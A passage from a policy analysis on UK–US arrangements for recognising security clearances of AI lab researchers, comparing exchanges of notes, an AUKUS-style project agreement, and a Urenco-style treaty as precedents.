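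The two governments could do something similar for AI models. When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, its order did not distinguish between a researcher the company had screened and a stranger. A future order could exempt people in London who had passed a British check that the US had recognised in advance. They could keep working while the governments argued about everyone else.

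An exchange of notes like the one in 2011 might be enough to set this up. It would also suit the labs' mix of nationalities, because the 2011 note covers dual and third-country nationals, whom clearance-based schemes tend to exclude.

The BPSS would be too weak a check for anyone who can copy the weights. It might expose an applicant with a false work history, but probably not a recruited spy with a clean record. Britain has stronger checks, but labs can't use them because of the ban on speculative vetting. The government would have to change that rule or create a new check for AI staff, and then find people to run the checks.

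It is less clear what Britain would accept in return, because the US has no standard check like the BPSS for private-sector employees who don't work on government contracts. Britain might have to accept the lab's own vetting, perhaps after an American agency had audited it.

In the June 2026 memorandum, the US offers AI companies help with vetting. This could be a starting point, but it is not an agreement with Britain. The two governments could exchange notes, but if these were no more binding than the 2011 note, a government could stop accepting the other's checks during a researcher's posting.

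### An agreement for named AI projects

The two governments could negotiate an agreement that covers a single project. For example, it could let a lab's researchers in San Francisco and London study weaknesses in encryption together, using classified material from both countries.

AUKUS provides a partial model. The UK government's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024) contains the text that Britain, Australia and the US signed in November 2021. Its rules on people were strict:

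- All three governments had to agree in advance on who took part.
- Each person needed official duties that required the information and a clearance from the government that gave them access. A clearance alone was not enough.
- Each government had to show the others its criteria for clearing people and tell them about significant changes.
- No government could pass another's information to citizens of countries outside the agreement.
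- Britain could not show American information to an American without US consent.

An AI agreement could add a list of approved buildings and a single assurance for each person, valid for the length of the project. An American posted to London for two years would then no longer need three visit requests in a row. Each government could also promise to tell the other at once if it withdrew someone's clearance.

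Keeping people cleared when they move between the lab's American and British companies would be harder. Britain can already transfer clearances between employers, and sponsors can look up whether a person holds one, according to the UK government's 2021 vetting guidance. The US would have to let an employee keep her American sponsor while she worked for the British subsidiary, which would be a considerable change. It would also have to release its material to Britain or approve a place in London to store it.

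If the agreement copied the 2021 nationality rule, it would exclude an Indian citizen with SC clearance, however long he had lived in London. That would make it unworkable for a whole research group, though a small team could probably work within it.

Everyone's access would depend on good relations between the two governments. Any of the three governments in the 2021 agreement could end it with six months' notice, and the others could then demand that it return or destroy the information they had shared. A lab could easily return documents, but if it had trained a model on shared secrets, it might have to destroy the model, and its researchers would still remember what they had learned. A dispute over something unrelated, such as trade, could therefore end a research project halfway through.

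The closest proposal is the Defence Committee's call for mutual recognition or continuity of clearances in AUKUS. Nobody appears to have asked for the same for AI labs. Gekker and colleagues suggest that allies might agree to share intelligence about threats to AI, and Nevo wants faster clearances for key industry staff so that they can receive classified warnings. Both ideas would help labs defend themselves, but neither deals with researchers who move between countries.

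### A treaty for one company

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, using centrifuge technology that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands developed together. The same technology can produce material for bombs, so the three governments have controlled it closely since they signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. When they planned a plant in the United States that would use the technology, they first had to agree with the US government on how to protect the designs.

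They signed a first agreement in April 1990, covering information for the project's initial phase. Under the text published by the UK government (1990), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible on the American side. A single "Tripartite Agency" represented the three European governments, and classified information sent to the US carried security gradings that followed European practice. The governments later renewed the agreement, and the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1993) records that it entered into force in July 1992. The same month, the four governments signed the Treaty of Washington, which covers building and running the plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO Treaties* (1992). Urenco (2017) said that its American business still operated under that treaty.

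An AI lab and the UK and US governments could copy some of this. One office in each country could be responsible for the company's secrets, so that a security officer in London would know whom to ask. The governments could also agree in advance how to mark documents sent between the two countries.

Urenco shows that governments can protect one company's technology across borders, but it is a weaker precedent for moving staff. The 1990 provisions on responsible agencies and gradings don't settle whether a British engineer's clearance would count at the American plant. US agencies also oversee classified information there. According to a letter on the NRC's website, the commission and the Department of Energy shared some of this work until an agreement between them ended in 2021.

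A treaty like this could also make a lab's staffing problem worse. Governments treated Urenco's centrifuge designs as secret from the start. If a treaty brought a lab's model weights under similar secrecy rules, many researchers who now need no clearance would need one, and in the US most foreign staff could not get one.

The lab might also have to accept permanent limits on how it used its technology. The preamble to the Treaty of Washington, posted as *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), refers to enriching uranium only for peaceful, non-explosive use. Twenty years after the signing, a member of Congress was still asking what the treaty allowed the plant's uranium to be used for, and *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey, 2012) examined the question for him. A similar clause for AI could conflict with the defence contracts that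 are labs' main reason for having cleared staff.

A treaty would also take time. The four governments took 27 months to get from their first agreement to the Treaty of Washington, which covered a single plant whose technology changed slowly. A lab might release several generations of models while it waited. Its competitors would each need a treaty of their own.
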